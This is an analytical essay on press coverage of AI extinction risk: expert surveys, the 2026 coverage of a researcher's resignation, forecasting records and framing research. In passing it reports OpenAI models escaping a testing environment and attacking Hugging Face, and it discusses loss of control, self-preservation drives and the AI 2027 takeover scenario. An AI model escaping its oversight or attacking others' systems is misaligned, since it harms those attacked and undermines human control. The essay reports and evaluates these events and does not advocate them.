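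Shakeel Hashim, an editor and grants director at Tarbell, which supports AI journalism, fears that AI coverage will repeat the false balance of climate reporting. In a piece for Nieman Lab, he recalled that journalists "peddled both-sidesism" for decades after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about climate change in 1988. He urged newsrooms to do better with AI.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the climate panel published nothing until 1990. The question was more open when reporters quoted a doubter next to Hansen in 1988 than it was in 2002. AI researchers have reached no conclusion about extinction comparable to the panel's in 2001, so the charge of false balance doesn't apply to AI coverage in the same way. Hashim could fairly reply that Hansen deserved serious attention before the consensus existed, but people remember Hansen because he was right, and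 plenty of other early warnings were wrong.

False balance is better judged one claim at a time. If experts are divided on whether AI will cause human extinction, quoting both sides isn't false balance. But it would be false balance to quote two sides on whether any serious researchers are worried, since some plainly are.

### What AI researchers think about extinction

The best-known figure, 5 percent, comes from a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, who defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

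In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent named misinformation. When asked about AI as a whole, 87 percent thought that its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

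| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 (15 percent of those contacted) | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median of 5 or 10 percent |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 (4 percent of those invited) | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3 percent named existential risk |
| Field | 111 (10 percent of those invited) | Are catastrophic risks from AI generally overstated? | 43 percent agreed |

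The first two results are compatible. A homeowner can think there is a 5 percent chance of a serious fire and still worry most about the mortgage. Someone who writes that only 3 percent of AI researchers worry about extinction is treating each researcher's top worry as their only one. Headlines in January 2024 erred in the opposite direction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes them as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. This wording made 5 percent sound like an agreed estimate, though about half of the researchers had given a lower one.

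Field's respondents were split between those who saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that people can always switch it off, and those who saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Forty-two percent of all respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A reporter could therefore write an accurate headline from this survey that was either reassuring or alarming.

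The least worried respondents also knew the least about the theory behind the worry. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. Field suggests that safety researchers should start by explaining such concepts. But skepticism may instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a theory unconvincing seldom learn its vocabulary. The sample was also small and included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field belonged to.

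Critics have objected to the AI Impacts survey's questions, sample and funding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many questions came from a doomer's perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part, but regretted it because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others objected to money from funders associated with the effective altruism movement.

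If worried researchers had been more willing to answer, the median would be too high. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so activists didn't produce the number. But the same evidence is a reason to trust the answers less, because people who had barely considered the question gave much the same answer as everyone else. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts treats the answers as rough guesses. Grace argues that they are still useful because they disprove the assumption that nobody in the field is worried.

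The rival survey has weaknesses too. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analyzed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, a rate of 4.3 percent. One of the researchers is Jack Stilgoe, whom Ball cited as worrying that existential claims serve as a smokescreen. His views are a reason for caution about this survey, as funding may be for Grace's, but neither shows that the numbers are wrong. Both surveys are also old by the standards of the field, since their respondents answered at least two years before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

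### The coverage of September 2026

Within two days of Coxon's resignation, his post about it had more than 150 million views, by Forlini's count, and Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. The Daily Wire listed The Wall Street Journal, Variety, TIME, NBC News and Fox among the outlets that ran the story.

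Little of this was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg credited the difference partly to public anger about data centers and partly to an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the amount of coverage is no evidence about the danger. (Whether public concern rose with the coverage is a question for polls.)

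Critics on the left and the right accused the press of spreading panic. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) called the AI apocalypse the networks' "latest form of panic". In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, the French media critic Thibault Prévost (2026) called the coverage a journalistic failure that delighted the industry. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in *The Intercept*, objected that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons.

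Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, made the fullest case against the coverage. He wrote that reporters had treated Coxon, a 27-year-old with four months at Anthropic, as a brave whistleblower although he offered "zero evidence". The Daily Wire also complained that reporters left out how briefly Coxon had worked there. They should have included that, and also that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But there was good evidence for Coxon's central claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed publicly, and another safety researcher there called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Bode also accused the press of telling people that software had gained human-level awareness, but Coxon's warning was about future systems.

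Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complained that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". This is a good criticism, and it applies equally to reassurances such as "decades away", which is also a round number. Ball's argument that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators also applies to both sides. It would discount Coxon and Hubinger, but also Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known reassurers, who made much of their careers in the industry.

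Émile Torres is sometimes grouped with these critics but has a different complaint. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, argued that journalists give a platform to people who warn about AI but don't understand those people's ideology, in which humanity gives way to digital "posthumans" who colonize the universe. On this view, which Torres formed after ten years in the movement, even an AI that did what its makers wanted would probably end the human species. If the account is right, readers who hear a call for "safe" AI need to know what the speaker means by safe. Nirit Weiss-Blatt asked for much the same disclosure in Freethink, but her reason was nearly the opposite, that the fear is overblown. The reply to both is that a belief's origins don't show whether it is true, so a researcher with strange views about the distant future can still be right that nobody knows how to control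 the next model.

Other writers think journalists underrate the technology, a complaint that predates September. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2025), the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose thought AI was bigger than most people understood, and the technology journalist Casey Newton warned skeptics against playing down what it can do. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* complained that papers like to call AI merely a "word guessing program". The phrase sounds technical and reassures readers, but describing how a system produces text doesn't show what it can't do. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, Kelsey Piper added that a critic who doubts everything about AI at once can no longer tell which doubts are more plausible.

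The journalist Max Read told CJR that this description of the press is wrong, because the leading technology columnists at the biggest newspapers are "unquestionably non-skeptics". He also warned that reporters who announce the arrival of AGI help AI companies raise money. Read and Piper may both be right, since a newspaper can publish both extremes, employing a columnist who expects AGI soon while running essays that dismiss chatbots as autocomplete.

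Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Even if nobody has the answer to the main question, reporters can still find out why experts disagree, what each side's case depends on and how many researchers hold each view.

### Proportionate coverage of a real disagreement

Reporters could have fixed false balance in climate coverage by giving the doubters less space, but that won't work for AI because many researchers hold views between the two quotes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent thinks Marsh is probably wrong but still considers the danger far too large to ignore. A story that quotes only one person certain of doom and another who sees no danger leaves out this view. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public talk about AI into hype, doom, denial and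 normalcy, and a story with two opposing quotes can represent only two of the four.

The statement "most experts think extinction is unlikely" can be accurate without being reassuring. Passengers wouldn't board a plane that most engineers thought would probably land safely. A reporter who uses the statement should include the experts' probability estimates, so that readers can judge whether the risk is too high.

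Reporters should also keep warnings as conditional as the speaker made them. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, pointed out that Coxon said AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and worried about what happens when people repeat such a warning as a date. Even if AI has dangerous capabilities by 2030, it takes further arguments to show that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will then kill everyone. Lund's "decades away" is also a forecast that needs an argument, and a reporter can ask what would change his mind.

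A more proportionate version of the invented story might read:

> A researcher who quit a leading AI company last week warned on Tuesday that the technology could wipe out humanity within ten years. Helen Marsh, who worked there for two years, said systems that improve themselves could escape human control, and called for a halt to training them. She gave no evidence for the date. Peter Lund, a professor of computer science, said human-level AI is decades away because today's systems fail at long tasks. Marsh replied that they fail less often every year. In a 2023 survey, half of researchers put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5 percent or more, and the rest put it lower. Their estimates covered a longer period than Marsh's ten years.

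This version is about 45 words longer than the original. Instead of his remark about train tickets, Lund gives a reason that Marsh can answer. Readers still don't learn who is right, because the reporter doesn't know.

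## Have the reassurances proved right?

A reassurance misleads readers only if it is wrong or unsupported. The reporter who quoted Peter Lund could not tell whether human-level AI was decades away. But well-known researchers have been reassuring the public about AI for more than ten years, and some of their claims are now old enough to check.

### Was human-level AI far away?

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overpopulated in hundreds of years, he said, and AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference a year later, and Stanford's business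 school quoted it the year after that (Stanford GSB, 2017).

Ng's claim is hard to judge because it was about evil or sentient AI, and there is no agreed test for either. He also said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". His reason was that translation software had been trained on nearly all the matching English and Chinese text in existence, yet translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Machines still learn from far more text than any person could read, but they have become good translators.

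AI researchers as a group never shared Ng's timescale. In a 2016 survey, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the survey with almost identical questions, and the date hardly moved. Thomas, Weinstein-Raun and colleagues (2024) reported that in Katja Grace's 2023 survey, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. The researchers also gave a 10 percent chance that it would happen by 2027. Anyone who wrote at the time that experts thought human-level AI was decades away had the middle estimate right, but left out the 10 percent chance that it would arrive within about four years.

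The wording of the question affected the answers even more than the year of the survey did. In the 2023 survey, the 50 percent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines beating people at every task. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the gap suggests that the researchers weren't very sure of either date.

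By late 2026, some of the people building AI expected AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October in *"It's Soon"*. Shane Legg, a cofounder of the company, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to a November report on Digg. Legg's term sets a lower bar, roughly an AI that can do the thinking tasks an ordinary person can. Both men have an unusually close view of the technology and a commercial interest in it. Their predictions are still forecasts, and if AGI arrives in 2055, "decades away" will have been right.

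Some old reassurances have held up well. According to a commenter in the 2015 forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), Yann LeCun said that human-level AI was not near. He thought people should talk about the risk but not act on it yet, because the public overestimated it. Eleven years later, human-level AI still hadn't arrived, so "not near" was a fair description in 2015. But a statement from 2015 is no guide to 2027, so a reporter who reuses a quote like this should check its date.

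### What AI supposedly couldn't do

In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI said people needed to learn how to control ultra-intelligent AI. LeCun replied that this was premature, because nobody had even "a hint of a design" for a machine that could outthink a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* gives his reasons, from a Wall Street Journal profile that October. Cats remember things, plan ahead, reason a little and have a sense of how the physical world works, and in LeCun's view AI models could do none of this. Clark (2024), in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, summarized another of the profile's points, that the models just predict the next word and seem to reason when they are only regurgitating their training data.

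The claim that AI models only regurgitate what they have memorized has proved wrong. A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize each. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this. He made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

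In November Levent Alpoge of Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, described it as widely considered the most difficult unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpoge guided Claude through the proof, but he also wrote that it "began to leave me in awe".

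LeCun's doubts about reasoning and planning have held up little better. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The research group METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. By April 2026 its estimate was three hours. A system that can complete three hours of skilled work is planning in any sense that matters to an employer or to someone worried about hacking. By October 2026 LeCun himself had shifted, saying that AI only reproduces existing knowledge except in mathematics and software.

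His claim about the physical world is still in dispute. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported his retort, after the Riemann proof, that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. He has a point. The researchers in Grace's survey had expected physical work to be the easier problem. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives their forecasts as 17 years for AI to be able to wire a new house and 27 years for it to solve something like a Millennium problem. Electricians still wire houses, but OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium problem about 24 years ahead of the forecast.

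Whether the models understand anything is also unsettled, mainly because people disagree about what would count as understanding. This matters less for judging danger than it seems, since a program that breaks into a company's computers can do the same harm whether or not it understands what it is doing. Physical skill is more relevant, because an AI without robots would need people to carry out some kinds of harmful plan, though not a cyberattack.

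AI systems have since gained several of the abilities that LeCun listed as missing in 2024, so a reporter who wants to quote "just autocomplete" or "dumber than a cat" in late 2026 needs to ask which ability the speaker has in mind.

### How well did forecasters do?

Individual quotes are easy to cherry-pick, so it is better to score many forecasts at once. In October 2026, Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, scored forecasts for the previous 18 months. He found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

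| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
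| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | Solution announced in September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | None so far |

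Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most, so the typical error was larger than the first two rows suggest. The biggest miss was in mathematics. The 2054 date comes from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, less than two years before OpenAI's announcement. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a bolder median forecast from its experts, a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but few of the experts can have expected one within a year.

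Many people's forecasts were too low, and Todd blames his own on two mistakes that others probably shared. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged progress that is steady on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Scores that double at regular intervals seem to change very little for a long time and then jump suddenly.

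In a Washington Post report of May 2023, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Concern About Deadly AI Overblown?*, Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere offered a common reassurance, that risk from technology is mostly "a gradual shift". The FrontierMath score rose from 40 to 94 percent in about nine months. That progress may well have been gradual in Hooker's sense, but most governments take longer than nine months to write a rule.

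Todd chose which forecasts to include in his review and had his own thesis to defend, and the measures lean toward mathematics and programming, where AI improved most. The cautious forecasters were right about the economy. Ng's record is similarly mixed, because in 2015 he named job losses as the bigger worry, and eleven years later Todd finds no large effect on employment. High test scores also don't measure how dangerous a system is. Still, the review undermines the assumption that forecasting slow progress is the responsible choice.

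It should also make people less impressed by credentials. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock's later research identified the superforecasters, but even their forecasts about AI were far off.

### Warnings that missed their dates

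People who sound the alarm have missed dates too. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five of its 11 entries and marked four of those five as misses. Geoffrey Hinton had said that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Forecasts that AI would write 90 percent of code and that AI agents would join the workforce by 2025 also failed, according to the site. The fifth forecast, of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true in 2025. Bolt (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, for the conservative site Townhall, that Hinton has since admitted his mistake about radiologists.

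This is compatible with Todd's result, though it seems to be the opposite, because the two cover different forecasters. The site collects bold claims by famous people, who tend to predict dates that are too early, whereas Todd mostly scored panels and surveys, whose members tend to predict dates that are too late. So whether a reporter chose a celebrity's deadline or a survey's median, the date was probably wrong.

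None of the site's four misses was a forecast of catastrophe. Most warnings that give a date for extinction haven't reached it yet, and Jacob Coxon's runs to the end of the decade. But such warnings depend on AI gaining certain abilities by a certain time, which can be checked before the predicted date of extinction.

The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and, in the darker of its two endings, replaces humanity. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called it a work of fiction. He thought there was only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and said AGI would arrive "years if not decades" later than in the scenario. He also supposed that the story needed eight separate developments, gave each a generous 5 percent chance, and multiplied them to get about four in 100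 billion.

Marcus was right about 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the scenario's creators Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 percent. They also conceded that AI was speeding up software research less than they had expected. Marcus's argument from multiplying the odds of eight developments is much weaker. It treats the developments as independent, although an AI that is great at research would make several of the others far more likely. It also gives the odds of only one detailed scenario, and AI could go badly in many other ways.

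The delay that Marcus expected may turn out to be short. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused some 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029, and their model gave the new pace a less than 4 percent chance. They warn that the hurried new analysis may contain errors. They deserve some credit for being so open about having been wrong, but a date that moves by more than a year in three months is too unstable to base a headline on.

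### What quiet years can show

People have warned for years that AI could kill everyone, and nothing like that has happened. This evidence for the reassurers' view seems hard to counter.

For a rare event that can happen only once, years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the risk is *r* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, which nearly anyone would find intolerable for human extinction, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. People living with that risk would most likely see a decade without a catastrophe, and many of them would conclude that the worriers had been foolish.

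Years without a disaster are some evidence that the reassurances were right, and the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a certain yearly risk and no risk at all are equally likely.

| Yearly risk the reader is considering | Chance of ten quiet years if it is real | Reader's belief in it after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% |
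| 2% | 82% | 45% |
| 10% | 35% | 26% |
| 20% | 11% | 10% |

A decade without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against a yearly risk of 20 percent, but only weak evidence against a yearly risk of 2 percent. It would discredit someone who had warned of near-certain catastrophe within ten years, but not someone who had warned of the 2 percent risk.

Even the table gives years without a catastrophe too much weight, because it assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. The AI of 2016 couldn't have wiped out humanity, so our survival that year is no evidence about the risk from the systems of 2027. Only years with systems capable of wiping out humanity are informative, and there may not have been any yet.

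By the same arithmetic, warnings are also hard to disprove, perhaps too hard. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, and ten years without one would be only weak evidence against him. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to correct the reassurances. The final outcome can't be used to hold either side to account, so it makes sense to press both for predictions about smaller, earlier events, such as whether AI systems get out of their test environments.

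### Control and motive

The unqualified claim that companies have their AI systems under control has been false at least once. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped while the company was testing their capabilities, according to OpenAI's statement in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach was serious, but the immediate damage was limited. That is some evidence for the milder claim that companies *could* control their systems, which may be true.

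LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had named much the same problem that week as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". They draw opposite conclusions because LeCun thinks the labs could fix the problem, which the researcher says they haven't done. Not every executive claims to have AI under control. After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

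The claim that warnings are marketing fits some speakers better than others. Wang and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI, but Coxon had left the industry when he accused it of not having internalized the "civilizational stakes", as Chivers (2026) put it in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on September 2, before Coxon resigned, covered a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. We can't tell from "dozens" how many officials disagree, and officials can be wrong about AI, but most of them presumably don't sell it. LeCun runs a new AI company, AMI Labs, so he has as much reason as any other founder to want the public calm.

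## Does a reassuring counterpoint cancel a warning?

Peter Lund's remarks that human-level AI is decades away may undo some of the alarm that Helen Marsh's warning caused, whether or not he is right. Political scientists have studied how people respond to opposing frames, and persuasion researchers have studied how people respond to a message that mentions the arguments against it. The two fields' findings suggest different effects when a warning is followed by a reassurance that goes unanswered.

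### What theory predicts

A single frame can shift opinion in its direction, but two opposing frames can cancel each other and leave people near the middle. Bingaman and colleagues took this prediction from the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who developed the theory of competitive framing. In experiments published in 2007, about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, Chong and Druckman found that a frame's strength (roughly, how convincing people find it) mattered more than how often people heard it. Opposing frames should therefore cancel only if they are about equally strong.

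Marsh and Lund look evenly matched because both are qualified and both give a rough timeframe without supporting it. A reader who had no opinion beforehand should still have little of one after reading the article. If Marsh had described a test in which an AI system escaped its makers' control, and Lund had still said only "decades away", Marsh's frame would be stronger and the reader would probably stay worried.

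Persuasion researchers would expect Lund to achieve less. In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of experiments that compared one-sided messages, which ignore opposing arguments, with two-sided ones. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that messages that raised and refuted an opposing argument were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Messages that left the opposing argument unanswered were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies. If half of all participants in an experiment agreed with the message, a correlation of −0.05 would mean that about 52 or 53 percent of those who read the one-sided version agreed, against 47 or 48 percent of those who also read the unanswered objection.

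If Marsh's warning is the message, Lund's reply is an unanswered objection to it. Suppose readers rate their worry about AI from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5. They average 4 without any article and 5 after reading only Marsh's warning. A correlation of −0.05 is about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.15 points on this scale.

| What readers see | Average worry if equal frames cancel | Average worry if Lund has O'Keefe's average effect |
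|---|---|---|
| No article | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Marsh only | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Marsh, then Lund | 4.0 | 4.85 |
| Marsh, then Lund, then Marsh's answer | Above 4.0 | 5.24 |

A counterpoint that cancelled the warning would remove the full point of extra worry, but one with the average effect O'Keefe found would remove less than a sixth of it. If the reporter let Marsh respond to Lund, O'Keefe's average implies that the article would worry readers more than one that had never quoted Lund.

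That average may understate Lund's influence. O'Keefe studied advocates who raise objections to their own case. Lund is a separate expert who disagrees with Marsh, and readers may give that disagreement more weight than an objection Marsh chose to mention.

One can also treat the reassurance as the message. Someone who answers a warning while reassuring people is giving a refutational two-sided message, which should persuade slightly better than reassurance alone. Melanie Mitchell did this when she explained how OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". Lund doesn't answer Marsh's warning, because he never discusses whether anyone could control the systems Marsh fears.

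The effect also varies widely between studies. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages. For the choice between presenting one side and presenting both, the average correlation across 107 studies was −0.002, effectively zero. But the 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study should nearly always fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. In the example, adding the other side would cut worry by almost 0.9 points at the bottom of that range and raise it by about as much at the top.

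The range is so wide partly because it combines answered and unanswered objections. But O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated 93 averages across the 30 choices for more specific circumstances, such as a particular audience or kind of request, and 90 of them still had ranges that included both positive and negative effects. A reporter therefore can't use general theory to predict how one professor's quote will affect one warning about AI.

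### Articles that give one side

Lund can cancel a warning's effect only if warnings change opinion, and one-sided articles about AI do change it. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans. Some read a 426-word mock news article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", others read a 405-word article about the risks, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. The two articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, the first promised teaching tailored to each student, while the second warned that students might stop learning to write.

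Everyone then rated the likely effect of AI on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). Readers of the negative article gave ratings 0.80 points lower than the control group, and readers of the positive article gave ratings 0.40 points higher. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points, while the positive one had no clear effect.

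The published text gives the same pair of figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for two different questions: whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and whether people support its further development. One of the pairs may be wrong, because a copying error seems more likely than two questions producing identical results to two decimal places.

The comparison with the control group also has a weakness. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule didn't apply to the control group, who had no article to read. That left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who had read the positive article and 877 who had read the negative one. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, they removed more than a third of the people assigned an article, and those who remained were probably more patient or more interested. The gap of 1.20 points between readers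 of the two articles is more reliable because the rule applied to both groups.

The study did not include a mixed article, and the researchers recommended testing one. If the two effects added up, readers of a mixed article would be 0.40 points more negative than the control group, because the bad news moved people twice as far as the good news. A reporter who gives Marsh and Lund a paragraph each may therefore not be giving them equal influence. It is uncertain how far this applies to articles about extinction, since the study's articles were about subjects like jobs, schools and surveillance, and the positive one described benefits rather than safety.

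### Tests with both sides

In a March 2020 survey, Bingaman and colleagues randomly assigned people to read a hopeful sentence about AI improving lives, a sentence about AI's dangers that mentioned the end of humanity, both sentences in random order, or neither. They combined each person's answers about AI policy into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more support.

| What participants read | Number of participants | Average support for AI |
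|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 469 | 2.50 |
| Hopeful sentence | 504 | 2.59 |
| Danger sentence | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both sentences | 473 | 2.55 |

People who read both sentences ended up close to those who read neither, as they would if the sentences had cancelled out. But the danger sentence had so little effect on its own that there was hardly anything to cancel. Only the difference between the hopeful sentence and the danger sentence was statistically significant, and Bingaman and colleagues reported that they had failed to find evidence of neutralization. (The paper also gives an average of 2.65 for the whole sample, which is impossible if no group averaged more than 2.59. The group averages agree with its other calculations, so the 2.65 is probably the mistake.)

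The failure to find neutralization is weak evidence against it, because the groups were small for the job. A standard formula gives the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting, where *n* is the number of people in each of two groups and *d* is the difference in standard deviations:

d = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

With about 480 people in each group, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect is a *d* of 0.18. The researchers made six comparisons, one for each pair of groups. Because more comparisons make a chance difference more likely, they used a stricter test, which raises the smallest detectable *d* to about 0.22. People who read both sentences scored 0.14 points higher than people who read only the danger sentence, or about 0.16 standard deviations. If that is the true effect of adding the hopeful sentence, an experiment of this size would miss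 it more than half the time. To reliably detect an effect as small as O'Keefe's average for unanswered objections, the researchers would have needed nearly 1,600 people in each group.

Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, a difference of 0.14 points or more would turn up about 1.5 percent of the time if the hopeful sentence had no effect. This passes the usual 5 percent threshold but narrowly misses the stricter one of about 0.8 percent. Both thresholds are defensible, the usual one because Bingaman and colleagues had specifically predicted this difference. The data suggest that a hopeful counterpoint has some effect on a warning, though a reader who sees "no significant difference" may conclude that it has none.

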